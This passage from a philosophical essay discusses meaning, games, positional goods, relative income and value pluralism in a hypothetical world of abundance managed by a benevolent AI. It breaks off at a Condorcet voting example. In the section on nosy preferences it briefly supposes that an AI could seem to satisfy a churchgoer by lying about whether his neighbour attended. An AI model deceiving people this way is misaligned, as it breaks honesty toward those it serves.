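A critic may say such a life is pleasant but not meaningful. According to Hammerton's account of the book, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Redundant people could not do this. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and he develops a theory of meaning on which that can be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never properly defends this theory against its rivals or says how to weigh wonderful experiences against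 a loss of meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the trade is worth making.

Both objections are fair, though Metz's requirement may be easier to meet than Bostrom and Hammerton suppose. The grandchild's visit produces value that only the grandchild can provide. People would lose the chance to do good on a large scale, but as Alexander observes, most of them don't do that now.

Hammerton also suspects that many readers will think deep redundancy is too remote to deserve 500 pages. Bostrom's best reply is that extreme cases separate values that usually occur together, much as a particle accelerator breaks matter into its parts. For example, a nurse today earns a wage, relieves pain and uses a skill in the same hour, so she rarely has reason to ask which of the three she would miss.

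### The experience machine

Pleasure, the first item on Bostrom's list, faces a famous objection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would believe that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know about the tank. She could choose the next two years of her life from a large library of experiences. Nozick set aside practical worries by assuming that the machine would work and that other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out for the sake of others.

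He thought people would still refuse. They want to do certain things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but a body in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made. If experience were all that mattered to people, they would have no reason to turn down better experiences, so something else must matter to them.

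This is good evidence about what people care about, but it does not refute hedonism. A hedonist can say that people are wrong about what is good for them, that they distrust the machine whatever Nozick stipulates, or that they may just be attached to the life they have. To test the last explanation, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had always lived in such a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, nearly half chose to stay. Contact with reality evidently matters less to many people than Nozick supposed. The students' answers don't support hedonism either, since people who stay may be thinking of their friends in the machine rather than their own pleasure.

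The thought experiment also doesn't count against Bostrom's utopia as a whole. People there could climb real mountains with real companions, and Nozick gives them a reason to prefer this to a simulation. His less famous "result machine", which would make whatever difference to the world a person would have made, is closer to a benevolent AI. Nozick objected that such machines live people's lives for them. That objection is persuasive when the machine writes someone's novel, but much less so when it cures somebody else's illness.

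### Games as the ideal life

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defended artificial purposes earlier and more boldly than Bostrom. The book is a dialogue whose hero, the idle insect from Aesop's fable, would rather starve than live like an ant. Suits defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Every game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line before anyone else, and rules that forbid the most efficient means of reaching it, such as cutting across the middle of the track. Players accept these rules because accepting them makes the activity possible.

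Suits then imagined a world in which machines supply every good on request, nobody has psychological troubles, and people have discovered everything there is to know. One inhabitant takes up carpentry because he misses working, although he could have a house just by asking. Another wants to do science and refuses to look up the answers. Both have chosen a harder route for the sake of taking it, so by Suits's definition both are playing games. He concluded that game-playing is what would make an ideal existence worth living, and so is what people are ultimately working towards.

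Suits's conclusion goes too far. Talking with a friend and listening to music are not games, and it is hard to see why plenty would end them. But Suits does show that plenty leaves room for difficulty and skill. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who builds on Suits's definition in *Games and the Good* (2006), thinks success in a game is an achievement because it is difficult, and that a difficult achievement is better still when its goal is itself valuable. If so, a world of games would still offer achievement, but without the added value of a worthwhile goal. Near the end of Suits's book, the Grasshopper similarly fears that most people could not bear their lives if they came to think they were doing nothing useful.

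John Danaher made Suits's idea part of a plan for society in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is bad for most people and that society should hasten its end. But he worries about automation spreading through the rest of life, because it cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. People could merge with machines to keep up, but Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", where they pursue games and other projects with low stakes. This doesn't require virtual reality, and a village football league would qualify. Players can still master a craft, make friends and show courage or generosity.

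Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, thought most people had no hope of finding real meaning in objectives that never go beyond games, and called the contrary view sheltered. Lederman replied that academics are, if anything, worse than others at living for their hobbies, because they love their jobs. Neither had data, and studies of retirement cannot settle the question because retirees still have useful things to do.

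### If AI could do it better, is there any point?

Much of the anxiety about purpose rests on the inference that there is no point in a person doing something an AI could do better. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects this inference in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it (quoted in Manton Reece, *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). People also greatly enjoy activities with no economic value.

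This argument works well for an amateur pianist but badly for a surgeon. The world's second-best surgeon is useful because the best one can't operate on everybody, but an AI surgeon could. In his own essay, Amodei imagines millions of copies of one system, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He concedes that people can still contribute economically today and may find meaning in it, but a post-instrumental world would take that contribution away.

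If a person wants only a result, and AI is going to deliver it anyway, her effort adds nothing. But if she wants to do the thing herself, as someone who wants to write a great novel does, AI's ability to do it better doesn't make her effort pointless.

Chess players mostly want to win by their own play. A player who asks a computer for the best move has cheated and does not get what she wanted. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but Lederman notes that chess has never been more popular. Computers can also beat people comfortably at e-sports, yet The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites a forecast that the industry's revenues will grow by 20 per cent a year to nearly $11 billion by 2032.

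Even games can lose some of their purpose when AI plays them better. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, later retired, saying that even the top human would face "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had wanted to be the best at Go, which no person could be any longer. Polak complained that computers have made championship chess a matter of technical preparation. Alexander fears worse for weightlifting. If scientists could calculate from a lifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, few people would bother to watch. Club players would lose less, since they never expected to be champions and can still surprise each other.

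Chess is an easy case, though, because people don't play it to meet a need outside the game. A biologist might spend twenty years looking for a cure for the disease that killed her brother, only for an AI to find one in an afternoon. Her main purpose would be achieved, and continuing the search would be pointless. She could repeat the work as a private puzzle, but it would be a different activity because patients would no longer depend on it.

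Lederman offers a consolation for not being first. If it turned out that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he relieved enormous suffering and the aliens did nothing for his patients. The biologist can't console herself this way, because in her case the AI helped the patients. Lederman accepts that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that the end of such work would be a real loss. But he thinks there is something narcissistic about lamenting the end of disease because it deprives one of the chance to be a hero. The biologist would surely agree, and would be appalled at the suggestion of delaying the cure for five years so that she could find it herself.

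She may still grieve her loss, which Lederman compares to the dying out of dialects in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his in-laws live. The dialects have separate words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation, which date from a time when people depended on chestnuts for food. The old people miss that way of life, but they do not want to go back to being unsure of their next meal.

Mathematicians are now living through something similar. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son teased her that a robot had solved it. Her first messages described the proof as bizarre and unreadable,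 and she suspected that a more natural one might exist. She also imagined a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas, which AI could check and carry out. Seven weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI proved another central conjecture in the field on the same day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hardly likes alcohol and asked whether anyone could blame him for drinking it.

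AI has done the most harm to the ambition to prove a famous theorem first, but mathematicians can still aim to understand it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code that nobody has read through. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting and explaining proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof should by definition give people insight.

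It is reasonable to value understanding, but this may protect less of the mathematical profession than it appears to, because an AI may soon explain its proofs better than any mathematician can. Readers could still enjoy working through the proofs, but they would no longer need a human to explain them. A mathematician who wanted to understand prime numbers would be better off than ever, but would be in the same position as the biologist if they also wanted to be useful to other mathematicians.

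If AI does everything better, a person can still have purposes that she, or someone who cares about her, wants her to pursue herself. She can still learn the cello, understand a theorem or keep a promise to a friend. She loses purposes that depended on other people needing what she produces, and ambitions to be first or best in a contest that AI has entered.

### Meaning without work

The writer David Chapman thinks people exaggerate the loss. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026; "eucatastrophe" is Tolkien's word for a sudden turn of events that averts disaster), he argues that meanings come and go all the time. An affair or a public quarrel that once seemed momentous fades, and new concerns take its place. He expects AI to change what people find meaningful, but not to greatly reduce how much meaning they find.

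Chapman also says that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many people enjoy their coworkers' company but find the tasks tedious. He suggests keeping the companionship without the tedious work, perhaps in a much improved version of village life. This fits the evidence that unemployed people miss more than their wages, although Chapman gives no figures for how many people find their work meaningless.

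But chores used to bring villagers together. Lederman describes women and men of an earlier generation in Val Camonica doing laundry at public fountains and making hay with their families. When machines took over the work, the gossip at the fountain and the picnics in the hayfield ended too. People in Chapman's villages would have to keep turning up for each other without shared chores, as choir members do now.

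His deeper claim is that meaning exists only in the present. He thinks people who fear that a perfect world would leave them nothing to hope for are using hope to avoid the present, and would be better off without hope. This view may help someone who keeps postponing life until the next promotion, but it fits long projects less well. An afternoon of cello practice is meaningful in large part because the player is improving, and she could hardly enjoy it in the same way if she didn't care how well she would play next year.

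### How good could such lives be?

The discussion so far has mostly been about what people could keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, asked instead how much better life could get, in a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 that he called fun theory. He wanted to know why traditional heavens sound so dull, and whether people who lived for an extremely long time would run out of things worth doing. He argued that a fixed set of pleasures would become boring, but that minds able to grow could keep moving on to richer problems. Removing drudgery should therefore make room for better challenges, because a life with none would be no more fun than a video game without obstacles.

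Yudkowsky also worried that people might become minor characters in their own lives if a far greater mind resolved their every difficulty. He suggested that an AI might do better to improve the background conditions, much like improving the laws of nature, and then leave people to live by their own efforts within them. Such restraint is much harder to accept when the difficulty is cancer than when it is a crossword. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber could face real danger. Alexander likes the idea but asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue.

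The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that most visions of utopia are far too modest because they take present life, remove the problems and add more of the best parts. In a comparison he borrows from Bostrom, apes deciding whether to evolve into humans might have listed unlimited bananas as the main advantage. Carlsmith argues that people's own best moments of love, joy or beauty show that life can be at least that good. These moments depend on physical processes in brains that are small and slow compared with what physics allows, so there is little reason to think that they mark the limit. He concludes that the best possible future might differ from a repaired version of the present in the way that being awake differs from being asleep.

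The argument makes a strong case that better experiences are possible, but it is less relevant to purpose, unless deeper love and understanding bring purposes with them. Carlsmith himself thinks the most likely flaw is that human values may be too limited for us to care about anything so different. It is also unclear who would benefit. Someone might welcome a longer life and a better memory, yet doubt whether a planet-sized mind that began as hers would still be her.

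The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone's present values are a good guide. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he says he cares more about what vastly more capable creatures would do than about how someone like Bostrom would pass the time among them. He also thinks people like us probably wouldn't stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. He objects that Bostrom writes for academics in rich Western countries and has little to offer people who prize honour, conquest or many descendants.

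Asking what a benevolent AI could do for people already sets aside Hanson's doubts about control. People will also care how they live even if greater minds are doing more interesting things. Hanson's point about culture is harder to answer. The traditions and duties to ancestors that Bostrom describes would appeal to many people outside universities, but no utopia could satisfy everyone who wants to conquer others.

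### Would the world stay solved?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that reproduction by those who want many descendants would bring scarcity back. Evolution needs only heritable traits that affect how fast things reproduce. Once any person or AI can copy itself and pass on its design, its lineage grows exponentially as long as births exceed deaths. Even those who do not want to reproduce must then compete with the growing population for resources.

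Expanding into space would not solve the problem, because population can grow much faster than territory. Suppose a lineage doubles every century while its territory expands in all directions at close to the speed of light. Between the years 100 and 10,000, the territory's volume would grow a million times, while the population, unchecked, would grow about 600 billion billion billion times. Schwitzgebel concludes that anyone who wanted to turn a mountain into sweets would find thousands of other superintelligences with different plans for it. They might compete peacefully or even cooperate on beautiful projects, but they would all still have plenty of challenges.

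He allows that some futures might avoid such competition, but he guesses that they would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage would be enough to restart it. A benevolent AI that governed everyone could perhaps limit reproduction, but this would require permanent control over people's lives, which many would resent. Competition among superintelligences also might not give ordinary people back their purposes. If a woman needed an AI to defend her land against other AIs, the struggle would be real, but her own efforts would not affect its outcome.

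The economist Tyler Cowen expects the nearer future to be full of purpose for a different reason. In a 2026 talk on human life after artificial general intelligence, he predicted that absorbing the technology would take many years, that plenty of jobs would still need people, and that the stakes would be dramatic. He said people alive today would have to cope with too much meaning and might find it exhausting. His argument seems plausible for the transition, but it offers less to their grandchildren, who may grow up after the transition ends.

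## Which conflicts between people would remain amid plenty?

Those grandchildren might have every manufactured good they could use and still want things they cannot all have. Production settles a conflict when it can give each side a copy of what it wants, but not when people compete for rank, for unique things and places, for a particular person's love or attention, or for power over institutions they share. It also can't satisfy people who want someone else to live a certain way.

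Losing such a conflict often limits a person's fulfilment without blocking it. A sculptor who never wins the prize she hoped for still has her work and her friends. A conflict blocks fulfilment when it deprives the loser of something almost every good life needs, such as company or the freedom to live by their own beliefs.

### Hirsch's social limits

The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods", gave the classic account of this kind of scarcity in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted the material economy, whose output can keep growing as people learn to make more from the same raw materials, with the positional economy. His definition of the latter, reproduced in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or that become crowded as more people use them.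 For example, a street can have only one tallest house, however cheap bricks become, and a quiet beach stops being quiet once everyone can afford to travel there.

Hirsch thought what Keynes called relative needs would take up more and more of economic life as people satisfied their other wants. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access or leadership positions, so further output does less and less to give people what they want. A spectator who stands on tiptoe sees better, but not if the whole crowd does the same. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) presents this as Hirsch's explanation of why rich societies pursue growth so hard when it brings them so little satisfaction.

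Many goods are only partly positional. A degree may help its holder beat other applicants, an advantage that disappears when everyone has one. But it may also teach her chemistry, which is no less useful when others know it too. In his reflections on the University of Ferrara page, Hirsch's son Donald recalls that MIT stressed, when it put its course materials online, that reading them was not the same as an MIT education. An AI tutor could close much of the gap in teaching, but MIT would still have the same number of places.

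Gershuny objected in *Standing on each other's shoulders?* (1978) that growth does far more than raise the prices of scarce positional goods. He was surely right about medicine, since a cure for arthritis relieves a patient's pain just as well when all her neighbours get it too.

### Frank's spending races

The economist Robert Frank explained how people can waste resources on contests for rank even if each of them chooses sensibly. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house when everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house when everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people take the smaller house, but that most would also rather have four weeks' holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one. Frank concludes that housing is more positional than leisure,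 meaning that its value depends more on what others have. But the two choices aren't quite parallel. Coming out ahead means giving up a quarter of the floor space but half the holiday, so someone who cared equally about rank in both could give the same answers.

If people do care more about rank in housing than in leisure, each has a reason to work longer for a bigger house. When everyone does this, their ranks stay the same and they all have less free time. Frank compares this to an arms race, in which two countries spend ever more on weapons and neither becomes safer. The race would not occur if people cared just as much about rank in leisure, because working longer would then lose them as much rank as the bigger house gained.

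Frank thinks such races spread downwards. When the rich build bigger houses, people slightly less rich come to expect more, and so on down the scale. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that he says traditional theories predict. Easier credit or changing tastes could also explain some of the growth.

Much of this spending has little to do with envy. Parents stretch their budgets to buy homes in expensive areas because their children would otherwise go to worse schools. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), Frank describes job candidates who wear custom-tailored suits to interviews, which makes it harder for everyone else to make a good impression. A benevolent AI could end many of these contests by making every school good and giving everyone an income that didn't depend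 on an interview.

Frank would use taxes to slow the other races, much as governments charge for pollution. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?* he argues that many of them meet John Stuart Mill's condition for restricting freedom, which is that the restriction prevents harm to others. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, accepts that the scarcity is real but argues that he overstates the case for government action, because other mechanisms reduce the waste. An AI could stop the race, but not always to everyone's benefit. According to the model in *Cardinal Sins?*, the pattern of spending that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than the race did, because they have to pay for the harm they do to people below them.

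### If everyone became twice as rich

A simple formula shows how much depends on the strength of these comparisons. Suppose that a person's wellbeing is

(1 − a) · ln(own income) + a · ln(own income ÷ average income)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight she gives to relative income. Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, use a formula of this type to explain the Easterlin paradox.

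If her income alone doubles, both terms rise and she gains ln 2, or 0.69, whatever a is. If everyone's income doubles, her ratio to the average stays the same, so only the first term rises and she gains (1 − a) · ln 2. That is 0.69 if a is 0, 0.35 if a is 0.5, and nothing if a is 1. If everyone else's income doubles and hers does not, she loses a · ln 2, even though she can buy as much as before.

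If a is 0.5, an AI that made everyone a thousand times richer would benefit each person as much as making that person alone about 32 times richer. That is still a large benefit, and under this formula growth is useless only if a is exactly 1. But the formula may overstate the value of growth, because it implies that people always benefit from consuming more. Clark and colleagues also consider a version in which the benefit of a person's own consumption levels off. In that version, further growth in a very rich society adds almost nothing, and people can gain little except by rising in rank.

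A benevolent AI could also distribute income more evenly. The second term, averaged over everyone, is zero when all incomes are equal and negative otherwise, so equal incomes would eliminate the loss from comparing incomes. People could still compare other things, such as their looks or their grandchildren.

### How much do people care about relative income?

Economists often estimate a by checking whether, among people with the same income, those whose neighbours or colleagues earn more are less satisfied. They then compare the harm from others' income with the benefit of one's own. If the harm is half as large as the benefit, a is 0.5.

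In some of the studies that Clark and colleagues review, other people's income lowers satisfaction about as much as a person's own income raises it. Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald found this for job satisfaction and the income of comparable workers in Britain, and John Helliwell and Haifang Huang found it for life satisfaction and neighbours' incomes in Canada. In data on 9,200 Chinese households, John Knight and Lina Song found that 70 per cent of people compared themselves with their own village. Those who put their income far above the village average were about a point happier, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who put it far below, even after allowing for their actual income.

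These are correlations, and happy people may rate their own standing more highly. If a were 1, it would also be hard to explain Stevenson and Wolfers's finding that people in richer countries are more satisfied, unless people compare themselves with foreigners too.

Surveys that ask people to choose between imaginary societies suggest a smaller value of a. Alpizar and colleagues found in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* that most people care about both absolute and relative levels, even for holidays, which economists had considered hardly positional. Their results put a at about 0.45. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather have €3,000 a month when others had €2,000, or €4,000 when others had €6,000. Only 32.8 per cent chose the lower income and higher rank.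 Under the formula above, anyone with a value of a greater than about 0.26 should have chosen it. Either most people care less about rank than that, or they are reluctant to admit how much they care. Their child's IQ was the only item for which more people preferred a relative advantage to an absolute one.

Experiments can better separate cause from effect. In *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 6,600 Finns aged 35 to 45, asking them to guess how their incomes ranked. Most guessed too low. The researchers then told some respondents their true rank among people of the same age, occupation, education or municipality, or in the whole country. Learning that they ranked ten percentage points higher among people their age than they had thought raised respondents' satisfaction with their income by about 0.11 standard deviations. The effects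 on life satisfaction were smaller and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Learning their national rank made no clear difference even to satisfaction with income.

In 2001 it became easy to look up a neighbour's income in Norway's online tax records. Perez-Truglia (2020) found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that the gap between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29 per cent in happiness and 21 per cent in life satisfaction. He suggests that some of this, though probably not all, came from people changing their view of where their income ranked. An AI could make incomes private again, but a violinist would still know where she sat in the orchestra, and the Finnish results suggest that such local comparisons are the ones people feel.

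*On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) reports that relative income affects life satisfaction less in rich countries than in poor ones, while absolute income affects it more. Hirsch, by contrast, expected rank to matter more as societies grew richer. The paper also finds that relative income matters less where people trust each other and more where incomes are unequal. These findings are encouraging for a rich society that shares its wealth, although no country in the data was near the plenty that AI might bring.

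### Would people just compete for status?

Matthew Barnett's *We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI* (January 2025) disputes the prediction that, once AI has made goods abundant, status will be the only scarce thing left and people will spend their lives competing for it. Barnett argues that AIs will join human society as friends, romantic partners and rivals, and may come to make up most of people's social connections. He thinks that someone who discovered her closest friend had always been a robot would be confused but would still care about the friend. He also expects people to upgrade their minds, perhaps after moving them onto computers, until competing with ordinary humans would seem absurd to them.

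Neither argument shows that status would stop being scarce. Upgraded minds could compete with each other as fiercely as people do now. AIs would be odd rivals for people because they would always win. One commenter on the post compares such a contest to toddlers playing basketball against professionals, and another expects people to bar AIs from their competitions, as sports separate competitors by weight.

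Barnett's point about friendship is more promising. Another commenter thinks that people usually fixate on status because they feel insecure, and that those who felt safe and loved would care less about it, as parents absorbed in family life often do. But an AI may not be able to give people that security. The friend in Barnett's example seemed to have a life of her own, and a companion that a company built to be agreeable might not.

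People who dismiss the idea of "post-scarcity" point out that the world already has enough wealth to give everyone a decent standard of living, yet many people remain poor and many rich people still work long hours, partly because they are competing for money and power. They argue that if technology could end the rat race, it should have made more progress by now. They expect AI to make things worse, because people would stop feeling useful while status remained as scarce as before.

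This is right about scarcity, but it doesn't follow that most people would be miserable. People fight for rank today partly because losing can leave them materially worse off, as it does the parents and job candidates in Frank's examples. If everyone had a good home and good doctors regardless of rank, someone who came last in a contest would lose only the contest. Frank also thinks people evolved to care about local rank because the highest-ranking got fed in a famine, so losing would probably still hurt somewhat even when it was no longer dangerous.

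There could also be many more status hierarchies. A town with two hundred clubs can have two hundred people at the top, and its best bell-ringer need not care who leads the beekeepers. Virtual worlds could let everybody beat AI opponents, which would satisfy people who enjoy winning but not those who want human admirers, because people have limited attention to give. People would also find it hard to ignore which clubs outsiders respected.

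Barnett claims only that people probably won't *just* play status games, and he seems right. Competition for rank would limit many lives, but it would block fulfilment mainly for people who could accept only first place, or whose community ranked everyone on a single scale and despised those at the bottom. An AI could try to change people so they stopped caring about rank, but that would raise questions of paternalism.

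### Places and people that cannot be copied

Land would remain limited even with superintelligent AI. The Economist suggests that if an extremely wealthy society had not spread into space, housing might absorb much of its wealth, as it does in rich countries today. Hirsch observed that every American might own a car, but they could never all have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, thinks Hirsch took a sound idea in a needlessly gloomy direction.

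Lee is surely right about holiday homes, since a good simulation could give everyone the view from an uncrowded beach in the Hamptons. It would do less for a woman who wants to live in the house where she grew up, and nothing for two religions that claim the same hill, because each religion cares about what happened on that particular hill.

An AI could still help people share such places fairly. Donald Hirsch suggests giving each London resident an equal allowance of scarce road space and perhaps letting people trade it. He points out that poorer people would probably sell theirs, though this would matter less if incomes were equal. The woman who loses the draw for her childhood home will be sad but can live well somewhere else. Believers whose faith requires them to worship on the hill lose more, and if they can never go there, they may be unable to live what they regard as a good life.

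The same problem arises when people want time with the same person. If separated parents both want their daughter at home on weekday evenings, no increase in output will give her more evenings. Greater wealth may even have made attention scarcer. Hirsch argued that as people consume more goods, they have less time for friendships. An AI that took over people's work could reverse that and might greatly increase the total attention they give each other, but it could not give everyone more attention from the same person. A famous novelist could not answer a million letters, and replies from an AI in her style would satisfy only readers who didn't need them to come from her.

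Romantic love is the clearest case. If two men love the same woman, at least one of them may be disappointed, and a simulation of her would not be what he wanted. An AI might introduce him to someone else, but it could not make her love him without interfering with her feelings. People generally recover from such disappointment and may find other partners. A man whom nobody loves has a much worse problem, but he isn't competing for one particular person, and more free time and better introductions might help him.

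### Shared rules and nosy preferences

A society can produce more of almost anything people compete for, but its members must still share one set of laws. If half the parents at a school want it to teach religion and half don't, a bigger budget can improve the teaching but can't settle the disagreement. A virtual city might satisfy someone who enjoys governing, but someone who wants to change the law needs power over the real city. If an AI took over administration, people would have fewer offices to compete for but more reason to fight over the AI's instructions.

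In a society of ten million citizens, equal votes would give each person a ten-millionth of the power, which would disappoint ambitious people but do them little harm. The scope of what the majority can decide matters more, because people can live well after losing a vote about a park but might not after losing one about whether they may practise their religion. Moving to separate communities could settle some of these disputes, but not those over institutions that the communities still have to share.

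Some of the most bitter disputes arise from nosy preferences, which are preferences about how other people live. *Nosy Preferences, Benevolence, and Efficiency* (Dave and Dodds, 2012) describes them as rankings over the specific actions of others, and distinguishes them from benevolence, which is concern for how well others fare. A man who wants his neighbour in church on Sunday, for example, has a nosy preference. Plenty would not satisfy it and may frustrate it further, because richer people can afford to live in more ways that their neighbours dislike. A simulated village full of churchgoers would not help either, since the man wants his actual neighbour to go. The AI could satisfy him only by persuading or forcing the neighbour to go, though it could appear to satisfy him by lying about whether the neighbour went.

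The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a society should disregard people's wishes about what others do or get. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he called these external preferences, as distinct from personal preferences about what someone does or gets herself, and argued that counting them amounts to double counting. If Ann wants a garden and five friends want her to have it, counting all six wishes gives Ann's garden more weight than a garden for someone equally keen who has no friends.

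The distinction between nosy preferences and preferences about one's own life is hard to apply. Graham argues in *Are All Preferences Nosy?* that any case for excluding nosy preferences must rely partly on the consequences of acting on them, and that every other preference then shares some of the features people object to. A woman's wish to sleep at night is about her own life, but satisfying it requires the drummer next door to stop. An AI would need a further principle to distinguish her preference from the churchgoer's, such as whether the neighbour's conduct affects her in any way apart from her disapproval. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox shows that even a very modest right to decide one's own affairs can conflict with what everyone prefers, once people have preferences about each other's lives.

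In most cases the person with the nosy preference has less at stake. The man can live a full life while his neighbour stays in bed on Sundays, but the neighbour would lose an important freedom if the AI made him go to church. This is much harder to say to a mother who believes her son will be damned unless he returns to the faith. Nothing an AI could produce would console her, and if it left her son free to choose, she might grieve for the rest of her life.

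## Can one planner serve people whose values conflict?

A benevolent AI in charge of public decisions could not give the mother a believing son and also leave him free to abandon the faith, so it would have to decide which mattered more. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that many conflicts of this kind have no single right answer, however much anyone knows, so even a deep understanding of ethics might not settle the question.

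### Berlin's value pluralism

According to Berlin's value pluralism, there are several real values, which can conflict and have no common measure. Liberty can conflict with equality, and knowledge with happiness. A judge who shows a thief mercy gives up some justice, even if mercy was the better choice in that case. Berlin defined this view against what he called monism, which he rejected for values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin explains that a monist believes every genuine question has one true answer, that people can in principle find it, and that all the true answers are compatible.

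When two values have no common measure, neither is better than the other, but they are not equal either. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. The Mises Review, discussing a book on Berlin by the philosopher John Gray, illustrates this with athletes. Suppose that neither Joe DiMaggio, a baseball player, nor Joe Namath, an American footballer, was the better athlete. If they were exactly equal, anyone better than DiMaggio would also be better than Namath. But Babe Ruth, another baseball player, could have been better than DiMaggio without being better than Namath, so DiMaggio and Namath would not be equal even though neither was better.

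Pluralism differs from relativism. Berlin's model of a relativist was someone who says that he likes his coffee white, you like yours black, and neither preference is better. A relativist would say the same about human sacrifice. Berlin thought people have enough in common to understand each other's values, and that this shared nature limits what anyone can reasonably defend. Critics have often replied that pluralism is still relativism, and Berlin made this objection easier to raise by describing values as both objective and created by humans.

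Pluralism is also a claim about conflict between values, which is different from disagreement between people. A doctor can face a conflict between telling a dying patient the truth and leaving him his hope, even if nobody disagrees with the doctor. And two people can disagree about a question that has one right answer, such as the distance to the moon.

How much conflicting values limit a planner depends on how far people can compare them. On a moderate reading of Berlin, no general scale or formula ranks values, but people can still judge well in particular cases, so an AI could govern as a good judge does. On a radical reading, nobody can compare them at all, so an AI's choice between them would be as arbitrary as anyone else's. Everything Berlin wrote fits the moderate reading, though some of his more dramatic passages suggest the radical one.

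On either reading, more intelligence would not reveal one best arrangement of society. An AI could discard arrangements that were worse in every respect, but several good ones would remain, each lacking something that another had. Berlin called total human fulfilment a "chimera" and thought the idea was incoherent as well as unattainable. He meant that nobody can have every good at once. People can still flourish without having them all, as a nun and a war reporter can both live well even though nobody could combine their lives.

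### Could a wiser mind find the answer?

A monist can reply that values only seem incommensurable because people know too little. Berlin attributed a similar view to Enlightenment thinkers, who he said believed that genuine human goods are compatible and that conflict comes from ignorance or deception. Before thermometers, nobody could say exactly how much hotter one day was than another, but the days still had temperatures. A wiser mind might find a measure for values too. The athlete example doesn't refute this, because someone who merely didn't know whether DiMaggio or Namath was better would also hesitate to rank Ruth above Namath.

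The monist is right about many actual conflicts. Parents who quarrel over strict schooling might agree once an AI showed them how the children turned out. Invention can also help. A scanner that detected only explosives would make airports safe without exposing what else people had in their bags.

Other conflicts would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. If an AI could predict every effect of two tax systems, one of which leaves people freer and the other more equal, two citizens could accept all its predictions and still weigh freedom and equality differently. A monist can say that one of them must be mistaken only if there is a correct way to weigh the two values against each other. Nobody has found one, though a monist would expect that, given the limits of human minds.

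I doubt that argument alone can settle this, and an AI that claimed to have found the rate might not convince people who couldn't follow its reasoning. Berlin's practical advice doesn't depend on who is right. He thought our first duty was to prevent extreme suffering, and our next was to look for compromises that spare people intolerable choices.

### Arrow's theorem

An AI could go by what people want instead of judging between their values. It would then need an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences or welfare into one social choice. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found a flaw in majority voting, the most obvious such rule. Suppose three people must choose one use for a valley and rank the options as follows.

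| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nature reserve | Shrine | Racetrack |
| Ben | Shrine | Racetrack | Nature reserve |
| Cara | Racetrack | Nature reserve | Shrine |

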